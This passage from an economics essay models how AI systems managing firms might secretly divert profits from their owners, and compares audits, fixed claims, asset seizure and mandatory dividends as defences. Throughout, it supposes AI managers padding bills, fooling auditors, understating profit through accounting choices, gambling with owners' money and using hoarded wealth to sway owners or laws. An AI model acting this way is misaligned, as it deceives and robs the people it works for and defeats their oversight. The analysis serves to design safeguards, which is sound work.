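If the owners spend nothing, *c* is zero. All the money stays invested, so the owners' wealth and the diverted wealth together grow at *r*, while the owners' part grows at only *r* × (1 − *d*). By the time total wealth has grown by a factor of *G*, the owners' wealth has grown by a factor of *G*^(1 − *d*), and their share of the total is

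*G*^(1 − *d*) / *G* = *G*^(−*d*).

After total wealth has grown a thousandfold, owners who lose 10% of their returns hold about 50% of it and are about 500 times richer than when they started. Owners who lose 1% of their returns hold about 93% and are about 930 times richer.

The share halves each time total wealth grows by a factor of 2^(1/*d*). The freight company's manager diverts a sixth of the profit, so if the owner reinvested the rest, her share would halve after 64-fold growth. If the manager diverted only 1%, her share would halve after total wealth had doubled a hundred times, which is unlikely ever to happen in any economy.

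The share depends on how much wealth grows in total. The return *r* does not appear in the formula for the share, and it determines only how soon that growth happens. Wealth takes well over a century to grow a thousandfold at 5% a year and about 23 years at 30%.

Most owners also spend some of their money. Each year managers divert an amount equal to *d* × *r* of the owners' wealth. The wealth they have already diverted also gains on the owners' wealth, because it grows faster by *d* × *r* + *c*. Starting from nothing, it catches up after

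ln(2 + *c* / (*d* × *r*)) / (*d* × *r* + *c*) years.

| Return (*r*) | Share of return diverted (*d*) | Owners' spending (*c*) | Years until diverted wealth equals the owners' | Growth in owners' wealth by then | Owners' shortfall compared with honest managers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 0 | 139 | 512-fold | 50% |
| 5% | 10% | 3% | 59 | 2.4-fold | 26% |
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 135 | 14-fold | 7% |
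| 30% | 10% | 3% | 18 | 81-fold | 42% |

Diverted wealth catches up with the owners' wealth much sooner if the owners spend. A manager that diverts 1% from owners who spend 3% of their wealth catches up about as soon as one that diverts 10% from owners who spend nothing. Trammell and Patel argue that once nearly all income comes from capital, the people who save the most will end up with almost everything. A manager that never spent what it diverted would save more than any of them.

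The last column shows that the size of the hidden fund can overstate the owners' loss. When owners lose 1% of their returns and spend 3% of their wealth, the managers' fund eventually matches theirs, but the owners are only 7% poorer than they would have been with honest managers. Most of the difference between the two fortunes comes from money the owners spent and enjoyed.

### Recovering money too slowly

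Owners may get some of the money back, for example by suing. Suppose they recover a fraction *v* of the diverted wealth each year and again spend nothing. Their yearly losses are *d* × *r* of their own wealth, and their yearly recoveries are *v* of the diverted wealth. The two amounts are equal when the ratio of diverted wealth to owners' wealth is

*d* × *r* / *v*,

and the ratio settles there. If managers divert 10% of a 5% return and owners recover 5% of the diverted wealth a year, it settles at a tenth of the owners' wealth. If the return rises to 30% and nothing else changes, it settles at six tenths. To hold it at a tenth, the owners would have to recover 30% a year. If they also spent 3% of their wealth each year, the ratio would settle at 20% in the slow economy and 88% in the fast one.

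An AI auditor might find a padded bill within minutes, but a lawsuit could still take years, a delay that would do far more harm in a fast-growing economy than in a slow one. Over ten years, a diverted $200,000 grows to about $326,000 at 5% a year and to almost $2.8 million at 30%. If the owner then recovered only the original $200,000, the manager would keep about $126,000 in the first case and $2.6 million in the second.

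### How high the return might be

*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) uses several widely differing forecasts of economic growth under advanced AI as scenarios. At the low end, it converts the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimates of AI's effect into about 0.12% of growth a year. At the high end, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks growth could reach 30% a year or more.

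Most forecasters in a large survey were much closer to Acemoglu. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, AI experts, the public and "superforecasters", who have a record of accurate predictions. All the groups expected American growth of about 2.5% a year up to 2030. Asked to assume that AI would surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, economists gave a median growth forecast of 3.5% a year for the late 2040s, and AI experts gave 5.3%. The economists were very unsure, with a typical range of 1% to 7%.

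According to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey, the economists pointed to slow adoption, ageing populations and the time it takes to build power plants and data centres. The survey closed in February 2026, before much of this year's progress in AI, but this timing matters less for the forecasts that assumed rapid progress. Karger and colleagues also found that the experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy.

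One superforecaster, who blogs as Bayesian Investor, predicted that the American economy would grow 32% a year from 2030 to 2050. That would make it about 260 times larger, while growth of 3.5% a year would only double it. If wealth grew in step with the economy, and owners lost 10% of their returns and spent nothing, over 20 years their share of wealth would fall to about 57% of its starting level with 32% growth and 93% with 3.5% growth.

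Economists disagree about how much AI would speed up growth. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), Jones and Tonetti expect the tasks that are hardest to improve to hold back the rest of the economy, while Davidson and colleagues find that growth could still explode if automation advances fast enough. *AI and explosive growth redux* describes a simulation by the research group Epoch AI in which growth reaches 12% a year once AI does 40% of tasks, and becomes explosive near full automation, even after allowing for some obstacles. *On not feeling the AGI* objects that the simulation ignores regulation, law and social resistance, which could decide what happens.

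The model depends on the return on capital, however, which need not rise as much as economic growth. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate both for 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from the Anthropic Institute. In their most extreme scenario, growth reaches 15.4% a year, but the return on capital rises only from 6.5% to 8.3%, or to 10.3% if firms are slow to add capital. If those returns lasted, and owners lost 10% of them and spent 3% of their wealth a year, diverted wealth would catch up with the owners' wealth after 52 years at 6.5%, 45 at 8.3% and 39 at 10.3%. Korinek and colleagues warn that their own model does not yet link returns to growth, and that doing so could raise returns substantially. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates "many times higher than 5%" in a fully automated economy.

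The meaning of a 30% return is also uncertain, because it depends on what the return is measured in. In Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 interview with Trammell and the economist Alex Imas, Trammell imagined each robot turning into 100 within a year while the number of ballerinas stayed the same. A robot owner's return would be enormous measured in robots but much smaller measured in the ballet performances those robots could buy, because the price of robots would be falling.

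### Stewards who spent what they took

Human stewards' fortunes seldom grew undisturbed for long, because the stewards spent them and their heirs divided or squandered the rest. In the interview, Trammell called such losses "dissipation shocks" and said they had kept people who cared only about accumulating wealth from taking over the economy.

The stewards' extravagance protected owners only as long as it kept pace with the return. Suppose the return was 5% and the managers in the model spent 5% of the diverted wealth each year, which is everything it earned. If they diverted 10% of the owners' returns and the owners spent 3% of their own wealth, the diverted wealth would level off at a third of the owners' wealth. But if the return rose to 30% and the managers still spent only 5%, the diverted wealth would eventually overtake the owners' wealth.

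AI managers may have no personal wants, so they might never spend diverted money on themselves. Imas doubted that many people would keep accumulating wealth for its own sake, since most rich people eventually want to spend it or be admired for it. Patel replied that a few exceptions would be enough, because their wealth would grow fastest.

Diverted money may also earn less than the owners' money, which has the same effect in the model as spending it. Growiec and colleagues suggest that AI systems might become legal persons, operate through human "puppets", or work illegally. A puppet would probably want a share of the money, and a manager hiding from auditors would have to avoid many good investments. Hoarding hardware would be worse, since Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose about 30% of their value a year. But a manager that found the best opportunities first could keep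 them for its own fund and leave its owner the rest.

### Richer owners with a smaller share

Owners who are 500 times richer might not mind that their share of all wealth has halved. Millidge expects people to live much better even as their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Millidge thinks it is probably better to be a minor rich person with a country house today than to have been a powerful lord several hundred years ago. Millidge also expects people to keep political power longer than economic power, and expects governments to share out some of the surplus.

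But a smaller share of wealth means an absolute loss of anything in fixed supply. If owners hold half of all wealth and bid against AI managers for the same land, they can afford only about half the land, however rich they are. Growiec and colleagues warn that a human economy and an AI economy on one planet might conflict over land, energy and minerals.

The owners' gains also have to be safe. In *Give AIs a stake in the future*, Patel writes that people's shares in a stock market a thousand times larger will matter only if today's laws and property rights survive. Managers with a large enough fortune might be able to change those laws.

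AI managers could try to sway their owners with less than half of all wealth. Clive swayed the East India Company's shareholders with a fortune far smaller than their combined holdings. In the model, if managers divert 10% of returns and owners spend 3% of their wealth, diverted wealth reaches a tenth of the owners' wealth after about 15 years at a 5% return, or three years at 30%. The diverted money would be spread across many firms, so the danger would be greatest if their managers were copies of one system that used the money for the same end.

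## Fixed payments or a share of profits for owners who cannot check

A manager can divert profits more easily if the owner doesn't know how large they should have been. Owners who could not find out often asked for a fixed sum instead of a share. A landlord in London who let his Irish land to a middleman for £500 a year did not need to know the price of cattle or the state of the harvest, only whether the £500 had arrived. If he had asked for half the profits, he would have had to take the middleman's word for what they were.

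But the middleman kept everything above £500, and a bad harvest could leave him unable to pay. If both men could have seen the harvest, they might have preferred a rent that rose in good years and fell in bad ones. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, asks why bonds and similar contracts promise a flat sum when economic theory predicted that payments would vary with events. He answers that often only one party can see the event, and the other has to pay to find out.

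### Audits only after a missed payment

In Townsend's model, only the manager sees what the property has produced unless someone pays for an audit, which always reveals the truth. The parties agree beforehand how much the manager will pay and when an audit will take place.

Suppose an owner and the manager of his estate agree that the manager will pay 90 after a harvest worth 150 and 60 after one worth 100, with no audit in either case. The manager will always say the harvest was worth 100, so the payment has to be the same for every harvest that nobody audits. The manager also has to ask for any audit the contract calls for, and he will do so only if it lowers his payment. Audits are therefore useful only for reducing what he pays, which makes most sense when the harvest is poor. The result is a debt contract, with a fixed payment in most years and an audit when the manager says he cannot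 make it. Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, also found that this contract is the best available in a simple model of lending to firms.

To see what it saves, suppose the harvest is equally likely to be worth anything from 0 to 200. An audit costs the owner 10, and she needs 60 a year on average after paying for audits. If she claims a fixed sum *F*, and takes the whole harvest when it is worth less than *F*, she receives on average

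*F* − *F*²/400 − *F*/20.

A claim of 80 gives her 80 − 16 − 4 = 60, where 16 is what she loses to poor harvests and 4 is the cost of audits. If she takes a share of the harvest instead, she has to audit every year and needs 70%.

| | Fixed claim of 80 | 70% of the harvest |
|---|---|---|
| How often the owner audits | 40% of years | Every year |
| Average cost of audits | 4 | 10 |
| Owner's average income after audits | 60 | 60 |
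| Manager's average income | 36 | 30 |

The manager gains the 6 that the owner no longer spends on audits. If other managers would do the job for 30, the owner could raise her claim to 90 and receive about 65 on average.

Townsend shows that random audits can do better still, and treats this as a major criticism of the basic model. Suppose the harvest is worth either 150 or 50, and the manager owes 100 after a good harvest and everything after a bad one. After a good harvest, he keeps 50 if he reports it honestly. If he falsely reports a bad one, he keeps 100 unless an audit catches him, in which case the owner takes everything. Auditing slightly more than half of the bad reports is enough to make lying unprofitable.

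The owner must also be willing to audit when she has nothing to gain from it. Once an honest manager has handed over a poor harvest, an audit only costs her money, but if she skipped it, managers would report a poor harvest every year. The lecture notes *Financial Contracts and the Theory of Debt* say that debt minimises monitoring costs but is not efficient after the event.

### When no audit would help

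Sometimes an owner cannot prove what a firm earned, however much they spend. *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* (Bolton and Scharfstein, 1990) studies investors who encourage managers to pay them by threatening to cut off funding.

Suppose a venture needs 30 from an investor each year and earns either 20 or 100, with equal probability. Only the manager knows which. Everyone knows that it earns at least 20, so a court can enforce a payment of 20. If the venture lasts one year, the manager will always claim to have earned 20, and the investor will lose 10.

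If the venture lasts two years, the investor can make funding for the second conditional on the manager paying 60 after the first. The manager expects to pay 20 in the second year and keep 40 on average. After a good first year, he can pay 60, keep 40 and expect another 40 the next year, or pay 20, keep 80 and lose the funding. Either way he expects 80 in total, so he is just willing to pay the 60. The investor gains 10 on average in the first year. She loses 10 in the second if she funds it, which happens half the time, so her average gain over both years is 5.

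This works for the same reason that the threat of dismissal worked in Bengal before 1757, and it has a similar weakness: a manager has no reason to pay once he expects no more funding. It also wastes good businesses, because the investor has to close a venture after a bad first year to keep the threat credible, even if the venture would earn 60 on average from an outlay of 30. Bolton and Scharfstein add that rivals may try to make the firm do badly so that its investors stop funding it. Another haulier could cut its prices until the freight company's manager missed a payment. The investor could discourage this by being more forgiving, but the manager would then have less reason to be honest.

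Patrick Bolton later acknowledged that such models are too pessimistic about what investors can verify. If nobody could verify earnings, firms financed entirely by shares should not exist, but they are fairly common. In *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control* (Bolton 2014), he points out that investors can verify part of a firm's earnings and can spend money to verify more.

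### Fixed rents on Japanese estates

Aristocrats and temples, many in or near Kyoto, held much of the farmland in medieval Japan as private estates. After winning a civil war in 1185, Minamoto Yoritomo set up a military government, the Kamakura shogunate. According to *The Estate System*, he installed representatives called *jito* on selected estates to keep the peace and muster soldiers in return for part of the income. The proprietors had not chosen these stewards and could not dismiss them.

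Many proprietors came to accept a fixed yearly payment from the jito and let him run the estate. *The Development of Feudal Institutions through the Muromachi Period*, in *Japan: Documentary History*, translates a contract of 1308 that closely resembles Townsend's. The jito of a district in Bingo province promised 45,000 coins a year whatever the harvest. The proprietor's agents were to stay away, but if crops failed across the country, the jito could ask for an inspector to set a lower payment. If the jito failed to pay, he could lose the contract, and the proprietor's officials could return.

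The condition about a nationwide failure was shrewd because the jito could not invent one to get his rent reduced. A proprietor in Kyoto could not easily tell whether the crops had failed in one distant district, but he would certainly have heard of a national famine.

Proprietors did not always receive their fixed payments. The jito of Tomida, an estate in Owari province, had held a fixed-payment contract since 1211 but withheld rent several times, and the proprietor sued. In 1327 the proprietor dropped the suit in return for a new promise of 110,000 coins a year. At another estate, a temple on Mount Koya stopped sharing control with the jito in 1318. They split the land equally, and each managed its own half.

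These documents probably exaggerate how often jito failed to pay, because they all settled disputes, and a jito who paid on time gave nobody a reason to sue. *Jito-ukesho Policy of the Kamakura Shogunate and the Manor System* (Shimizu 2024) collects 114 records of fixed-payment contracts and related arrangements, and questions the older view that jito used these contracts to take over estates. In one case from 1192, a jito had kept sending 600 lengths of cloth a year even though much of his district lay waste. Someone with a superior claim to the district tried to cancel the contract, but Yoritomo upheld it.

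The shogunate could also enforce such contracts against a jito. At Koizumi, an estate in Echigo province, one jito lost his contract for not paying. When the proprietor sued the jito of the other half in 1288, the shogunate let those jito keep their contract, which had lasted about eighty years.

Historians disagree about what the shogunate wanted. *Japan: A Documentary History* holds that it encouraged such settlements partly to strengthen the jito. Shimizu argues that the shogunate consistently used them to keep the estates going, and that some proprietors welcomed them as a way to restore their income after a war. Nagahara (1990), in *The decline of the shōen system*, also describes the shogunate as struggling to restrain the jito, but says that its appointment of them began a long decline in the proprietors' power.

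On either account, a proprietor who took a fixed payment withdrew his own agents and relied on the shogunate's courts. The shogunate fell in 1333. Japan: A Documentary History describes a successor that needed its provincial governors to enforce its decrees but could not control them. The governors took over more and more of the estates' income, and the proprietors could do little to resist.

### The emperor's unpaid tribute

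The Mughal emperor Shah Alam II had an even weaker claim. When he granted the East India Company the revenues of Bengal in 1765, it promised him 2.6 million rupees a year, about a tenth of what Clive expected to collect. Because the sum was fixed, he could check the payment by counting the money, without an audit.

In 1771 the emperor left the Company's protection at Allahabad and returned to Delhi with the help of the Marathas, a rival power. Warren Hastings then refused to send any more tribute, arguing that it would end up with the Marathas and that Bengal could not afford it after the famine. Both arguments had some truth, but the emperor had no court in which to answer them and no army that could take the revenues back. The Company also cut the fixed allowance it paid the nawab of Bengal, from about 5.4 million rupees in 1765 to 1.6 million in 1772.

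A fixed claim saves the owner from having to find out what the property earned, but someone still has to make the manager pay. The jito faced a government that could cancel his contract, at least until 1333. The Company had little to fear from the emperor or the nawab. It was the stronger party in Bengal, partly because it collected the revenues they had a claim on.

### A fixed claim on an AI-managed firm

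Suppose the freight company's owner exchanges her shares for a fixed $700,000 a year, when the company could distribute $1.2 million. The other $500,000 must then go to someone else, perhaps the AI manager's supplier, which would lease the business much as a middleman leased land. If the law allowed AI systems to own property, the money could go to the manager itself.

The owner could check a fixed payment by looking at her bank balance, but that alone is not much of an advantage, because AI may make audits cheap too. If an audit cost 1 instead of 10 in the harvest example, the manager would keep about 39.6 under a fixed claim and 39 under a profit share, so the choice would hardly matter.

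The fixed claim is much more useful if the manager can fool the auditor. Suppose the manager can hide a quarter of any harvest, and audits still cost 10. The owner's average income from a 70% share falls from 60 to 42.5. Her income from a fixed claim of 80 falls only to about 53, because the manager does best to pay in full whenever the harvest is worth more than about 107. An owner who cannot judge her auditor therefore has good reason to prefer a fixed payment.

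But she would be handing over in advance everything a dishonest manager might have diverted. The surplus of $500,000 a year would lawfully belong to the manager or its supplier, so no auditor could object if either kept the money, reinvested it and grew richer every year.

A manager that keeps the surplus also has a reason to gamble. If a risky project succeeds, whoever keeps the surplus gains, but if it fails badly, the creditors bear much of the loss. Hart (2001) explains this problem in *Financial Contracting*, and Jensen and Meckling had earlier identified it in heavily indebted firms.

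Suppose profits fall to $800,000, so the manager can pay the owner her $700,000 and keep $100,000. It could instead make a bet that is equally likely to add $500,000 to profits or take away $700,000. On average the bet loses $100,000. But if it succeeds, the manager keeps $600,000, and if it fails, the owner receives only $100,000. The bet therefore raises the manager's average income from $100,000 to $300,000 and lowers the owner's from $700,000 to $400,000. If profits had been $1.5 million, the manager would have declined the bet, because it could have paid the owner in full even after losing and so would have borne the whole loss itself. The owner is therefore most at risk when the firm can barely pay her.

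A human manager might refuse such a bet for fear of losing his livelihood and reputation, but an AI manager might have neither. If copies of one model ran many firms, they might also take similar bets at the same time, so holding small claims on a hundred firms would protect an owner less than usual.

Over longer periods, growth could harm the freight company's owner more than gambling would. If profit grew by 3.5% a year, it would reach about $2.4 million after twenty years, and her fixed $700,000 would have fallen from 58% of profit to 29%. At 30% a year, profit would reach about $228 million. Her payment would still buy as much as before if prices had not risen, but it would be only 0.3% of profit.

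Shorter contracts would help. If the owner lent the value of her stake for a year at a time, she could ask for more interest whenever returns rose, and find out the going rate by inviting offers from several borrowers. This protects her as long as she can take her money elsewhere. A firm that had put her money into lorries might be unable to repay her at the end of the year, and she would have to bargain with it.

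The owner might have to bargain even under a long contract. Bolton cites Roberts and Sufi, who found that borrowers and lenders renegotiate over 90% of long-term corporate debt before it matures. A borrower who can pay may also refuse in order to force better terms, which economists call strategic default. The owner would then be negotiating with an AI manager that knew far more about the firm than she did.

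### Claims that grow with the economy

An indexed claim rises and falls with some outside measure. The owner might ask for $700,000 in the first year and adjust the payment each year in line with national output. She would keep pace with the economy without knowing what her firm earned.

Townsend cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's argument that contracts can depend only on events that both sides can easily verify. National output usually meets this test, as the nationwide crop failure did in the contract of 1308. But one side might control how output is measured. In 2005 Argentina gave its creditors securities that paid out when its economy grew fast enough. It later changed how it calculated output, and under the new method growth in 2013 fell below the threshold for a payment. In 2023 a London court ordered Argentina to pay about €1.3 billion. An index of the freight industry's profits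 would be risky for the same reason if copies of one AI model kept most of the industry's books.

The index may also grow faster than the firm. If national output rose tenfold while the freight company's profit only doubled, the owner would be owed $7 million from a profit of $2.4 million. The company would default, and she would again have to audit it. An index that followed freight more closely would reduce this risk, but AI managers could distort it more easily.

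A convertible claim pays a fixed sum but lets its holder exchange it for shares. Suppose the owner can convert her $700,000 a year into 70% of the company's shares. If profits grow to $10 million, she can convert and receive $7 million. The right to convert also makes gambling less attractive to the manager, because the owner can take a share of the winnings. When profits are $800,000, the manager's average income from the bet described above falls from $300,000 to $195,000. The manager would still keep only $100,000 by playing safe, so the owner would need the right to about 85% of the shares to remove its incentive to bet.

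She also has to know when to convert. A manager that wanted to keep the surplus could report modest profits for years and never miss a payment, and she would see no reason to convert. If she did convert, she would again be a shareholder who could not check the profits. Converting therefore works best when she can see for herself what the shares are worth, for example from a credible outside offer for the company.

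### Something to seize

Creditors have more influence over a manager if they can take the assets the business needs. Hart and Moore (1998), in *Default and Renegotiation*, model a manager who can divert all of a project's cash, for example by selling its output too cheaply to another firm he owns, but not its physical assets. He pays because the investor can seize the assets if he doesn't. Bolton calls this threat a "stick", in contrast to the "carrot" of further funding in his model with Scharfstein.

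Hart and Moore suggest that the investor could also be a preferred shareholder, who gains control of the assets if she does not receive a set dividend. This would suit an absentee owner, who could leave the manager alone as long as the money arrived and take control without proving any wrongdoing if it didn't.

Seizure works badly if the assets are worth little without the manager. Suppose the freight company is worth $12 million under its present AI manager, but its lorries and depots would sell for only $2 million. Replacing the manager and keeping the business running would cost the owner $3 million, while breaking up the company would cost her $10 million. Hart and Moore also note that an investor has no leverage over someone who can divert the assets as well as the returns. If most of the firm's value lay in software, the manager could keep a copy of whatever the owner seized.

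The assets also have to keep their value until the manager has paid. In Hart and Moore's model, the assets are worthless by the end, so the manager pays nothing in the last period. AI chips that lose 30% of their value each year would be worth about a third of their original price after three years, so the balance of a loan secured on them should fall at least as fast.

Bolton also warns that a firm may promise the same assets to several lenders. If the freight company's manager signed a promise not to borrow more and then did, the owner could sue the company but usually could not enforce the promise against the new lender. A registered charge on the lorries would bind later lenders too, so she would not have to watch the manager constantly for new loans.

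She might do better to own the depots outright, as the temple on Mount Koya did with its half of the land, and lease them to the AI-managed firm for a few years at a time. If the depots' land was scarce and several firms wanted it, she could learn its value from their bids, and the rent could rise with the economy at each renewal. She would still need a court that could evict the firm if it stopped paying.

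## Rules that force firms to pay out money

Owning the depots would protect only the depots. The freight company's owner would need a payout rule to draw money out without giving up her shares. Such a rule is a legal or contractual duty to distribute a set share of income or assets. A manager can't divert money that is already in the owner's bank account, and the payout, unlike a fixed payment, would rise as the company grew.

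Payouts can keep a great deal of money out of managers' hands. *Dividend Policy, Agency Costs, and Earned Equity* estimates that 25 large American companies with long records of paying dividends would have held $1.8 trillion in cash by 2002, instead of $160 billion, if they had never paid any. The estimate assumes that their managers would have kept the cash, whereas the oil companies that Jensen studied spent much of theirs.

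A missed payment can also warn the owner that something is wrong, but only if she knows how much was due. Suppose the rule entitles her to 30% of profit. If the manager diverts $200,000 of a $1.2 million profit and reports $1 million, her share appears to be $300,000 instead of $360,000. The manager can pay her that smaller amount on time every year without her noticing the shortfall.

Payouts also send managers back to investors, who examine their plans. The legal scholar Frank Easterbrook made this point in 1984, and Jensen later took it up. If the freight company needs $800,000 a year for new lorries, it can buy them from retained profits without any outside scrutiny, but if it has to pay those profits out, it must persuade someone to fund the lorries every year.

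How much this helps the owner depends on who provides the money. A bank wants to be repaid, so it might lend to a company whose manager diverts $200,000 a year if the loan is safe. A buyer of new shares would bear part of the loss and has more reason to look for the diversion. But both might rely on AI systems that make the same mistakes as the manager, and neither would examine a company that needs no new money.

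### What the rules require

American courts generally leave dividends to the directors' discretion. *Shareholder Dividend Options* (1995) criticises this approach for ignoring managers' opportunism. Some countries require companies to pay dividends, and American tax law pressures certain organisations to do so.

| Who must pay | Minimum payment | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Public companies in Chile | 30% | Net profit, including that of subsidiaries |
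| Companies in Brazil | Set in the bylaws, usually 25% | Net profit after a compulsory reserve and other adjustments |
| US real estate investment trusts | 90% | Taxable income, excluding capital gains |
| US private foundations | 5% | Market value of assets not used directly for charity |

The percentages are hard to interpret without the last column. A real estate investment trust (REIT) owns buildings or mortgages and avoids corporate tax on the profits it distributes. Suppose a REIT has $10 million in cash left after running costs and interest, and can deduct $4 million for wear on its buildings. Its taxable income is $6 million, and it must distribute 90% of that. This comes to $5.4 million, or 54% of the cash.

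Congress based the amount that foundations must pay out on their assets because income had proved too easy to avoid. Before 1969, a business owner could give shares in a family company to a foundation, deduct their value from taxable income and keep voting the shares as the foundation's trustee. If the company then paid no dividends, charities received nothing. Congress required foundations to pay out money in 1969 and set the amount at a flat 5% of assets a year in 1981. A foundation now owes that amount even if its shares pay no dividends, and it pays a 30% tax on any shortfall.

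A payout rule also gives owners little protection if it is easy to change or override. Alaska has invested part of its oil revenue in the Alaska Permanent Fund since the 1970s and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. State law sets the dividend at roughly half of the fund's average income. In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, and each resident received $1,022 instead of about $2,050. The state supreme court upheld the veto the next year because Alaska's constitution requires the legislature to approve the spending annually and allows the governor to reduce it.

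The dividend has stayed small compared with what the fund provides. The fund has grown to $91.9 billion and is sending $3.8 billion to the state (Alaska News, *Permanent Fund sends $3.8 billion to the state*, 2026). The legislature set this year's dividend at $1,000 and added $200 for energy costs (*Alaska to Pay Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief*, 2026). These payments total about $720 million, less than a fifth of the $3.8 billion. The state spends most of the rest on public services, so residents still benefit. But Keithley objects that cutting the dividend to fund the government makes it harder for poorer families to pay their bills (*Why the Permanent Fund Dividend is an important part of Alaska's response*, 2026).

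Chile's company law (Biblioteca del Congreso Nacional de Chile, *Ley 18046*, 2026) is much harder for shareholders to override by a vote. A public company can pay less than 30% only if the holders of every issued share agree, so a single shareholder can block a cut. The company must pay in cash. If it pays late, it owes interest and an adjustment for inflation, and the shareholder can enforce the debt in court with a certified copy of the minutes approving the payment.

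### Whether the rules work

*Agency Problems and Dividend Policies Around the World* (La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues, 1998) tested two explanations of why companies pay dividends. The first is that shareholders with strong legal rights force managers to hand over cash. The second is that managers pay dividends where shareholders' rights are weak, to earn a reputation for fairness before they try to sell more shares. Among 4,000 companies in 33 countries, dividends were higher where the law protected small shareholders better, which supports the first explanation. In those countries, fast-growing companies also paid less than slow-growing ones, perhaps because shareholders who trusted the law were willing to wait for dividends.

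If that is right, the owner of an AI-managed firm should not count on the manager to offer dividends to win her trust. But the comparison cannot show that the law caused the difference. Fidrmuc and Jacob (2008), in *A Cultural Explanation for the Agency Model of Dividends*, studied 6,982 firms in 41 countries and found that national culture explained dividends better than legal tradition did. *Regulatory Dualism as an Alternative Trust‐Enhancing Mechanism for Dividends and Debt* describes the evidence from later studies as mixed.

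Brazil is a more direct test because it has both weak protection for small shareholders and a compulsory dividend. Martins and Novaes (2012), in *Mandatory dividend rules*, found that dividends were higher relative to share prices there than in the United States, and attributed part of the difference to the rule. They also found that many companies used loopholes to avoid paying. Martins (2010), in *Regras de Dividendo Mínimo Obrigatório*, found that 35 of 83 sampled companies paid out a smaller share of net profit than their bylaws set.

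That figure probably overstates avoidance. Brazilian companies must first put 5% of their profit into a reserve. A company that did so and paid out 25% of the rest would distribute 23.75% of its total profit, so it would count among the 35 without having avoided anything.

Martins found that companies that had paid no dividends invested at almost the same rate as other companies in 2008, but expanded their fixed assets faster in 2009, by 2.8 percentage points a quarter. This is nearly the reverse of what should have happened if they had kept profits to fund good projects. In that case, they should have invested more than the others before the financial crisis of 2008 and lost that lead once good projects became scarce. Martins suspected that controlling shareholders had kept the money for their own benefit, but a prudent company might also save cash in good years and invest it when banks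 stop lending. The change between the two years was also statistically weak, except perhaps among heavily indebted companies, for which a reserve would have been most useful.

The main objection to compulsory dividends is that they reduce investment. Martins and Novaes found no such effect in Brazil, but Vancin and Kirch (2020), in *Mandatory dividend and corporate investment*, found one across 47 countries. They used 212,595 yearly observations of public companies from 2000 to 2016, of which 7,690 came from countries with compulsory dividends. They matched each of these with a similar company elsewhere, based on cash flow, growth prospects, size, industry, national income and legal protection. Companies under compulsory dividends invested less, by an amount equal to 1.3% of their assets. Investment averaged 5.1% of assets across the whole sample, so Vancin and Kirch put the reduction at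 about 25%.

The compulsory dividends came from only five countries, including Venezuela and Greece, which both had severe economic crises in those years. Matching on national income would not remove all the effects of a crisis. *Profit distribution and regulation*, which examined 1,654 distributions in Brazil, gives a less clear answer. Investors valued an extra unit of cash more highly in companies that paid only the minimum, which suggests those companies had good uses for it. Yet the compulsory dividend was associated with lower investment only in companies that chose to pay more than the minimum, which it should have affected least.

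Brazil's Ministério da Economia cited the 25% estimate when it proposed letting companies set the mandatory dividend at zero in their bylaws (*Relatório Tomada de Subsídios SEAE 02/22 sobre Flexibilização do Dividendo Obrigatório*, 2022). Associations of investors and analysts replied that companies had kept growing under the rule and that the law was already flexible.

Owners can gain from lower investment if a payout rule stops a manager from buying warehouses that would earn less than the owners could earn elsewhere. Vancin and Kirch measured how much companies invested, but not how much shareholders gained from that investment. They suggest a rule that requires higher payouts in booms, when cash is plentiful and easily misused, and lower payouts in crises, when companies struggle to borrow.

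### How managers get round them

A manager that owes a share of profit can reduce the payment by reporting less profit. Suppose the freight company's lorries cost $2.5 million. The manager deducts $250,000 a year if it spreads the cost over ten years, but $500,000 if it assumes the lorries will last only five. If the owner is due 30% of profit, the shorter estimate cuts her payment by $75,000 a year. She should get the money back later, when there is nothing left to deduct, but a manager that keeps buying lorries can keep postponing the repayment.

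An AI manager could do this more easily than a human one. Accounting rules leave many such estimates to the company, and software could try thousands of permitted combinations to find the one with the lowest reported profit. The owner would struggle to show that any particular estimate was unreasonable. Brazilian directors can also postpone the compulsory dividend by declaring that the company's finances cannot support it, and an AI manager could make a plausible case for that every year.

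Padded bills reduce the payment too, since whatever the manager diverts counts as a cost under the rule. Chile uses consolidated accounts, which prevent a company from hiding profits in its subsidiaries. These accounts would not help if the freight company overpaid its AI supplier, because the supplier is not a subsidiary. Some REITs similarly pay an outside adviser fees that reduce the income they have to distribute. A foundation can count reasonable administrative costs towards the 5% it must pay out, including salaries for the donor's relatives if they do real work.

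Firms can also satisfy the rule in ways that give the owner little. Tax rules let many REITs pay up to 80% of a dividend in new shares. If every shareholder received only shares, each would own the same fraction of the company as before, and the cash would stay with the manager.

A manager can also pay dividends with borrowed money, as the East India Company did. Suppose the freight company's manager diverts $200,000 a year and borrows enough to replace it and cover the interest, keeping the dividend at $1.2 million. After ten years at 10% interest, the company owes about $3.2 million, though the owner has received every dividend in full. To prevent this, Chilean law allows dividends only out of profits in accounts the shareholders have approved. The manager would then also have to falsify the profit, perhaps by recording the padded bills as investments. An AI manager could arrange many small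 loans quickly, so the owner should ask the lenders as well as the manager what the company owes.

### Paying the owner first

The owner could avoid arguments about profit by taking a share of revenue. On sales of $10 million, 3.6% would give her $360,000, as would 30% of honestly reported profit. Her bank could split each customer's payment as it arrived and send her share to her before the manager could spend it. Lenders to small shops already collect this way, by taking a cut of each card sale.

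Padded bills and accounting estimates would no longer affect the owner's payment. The manager could still sell haulage too cheaply to an affiliate, but diverting $200,000 that way would cut her payment by only $7,200, compared with $60,000 under the profit rule. The manager would gain more by telling customers to pay into another account. The owner could check for that without knowing anything about freight, by having a friend book a delivery and looking at the account number on the invoice.

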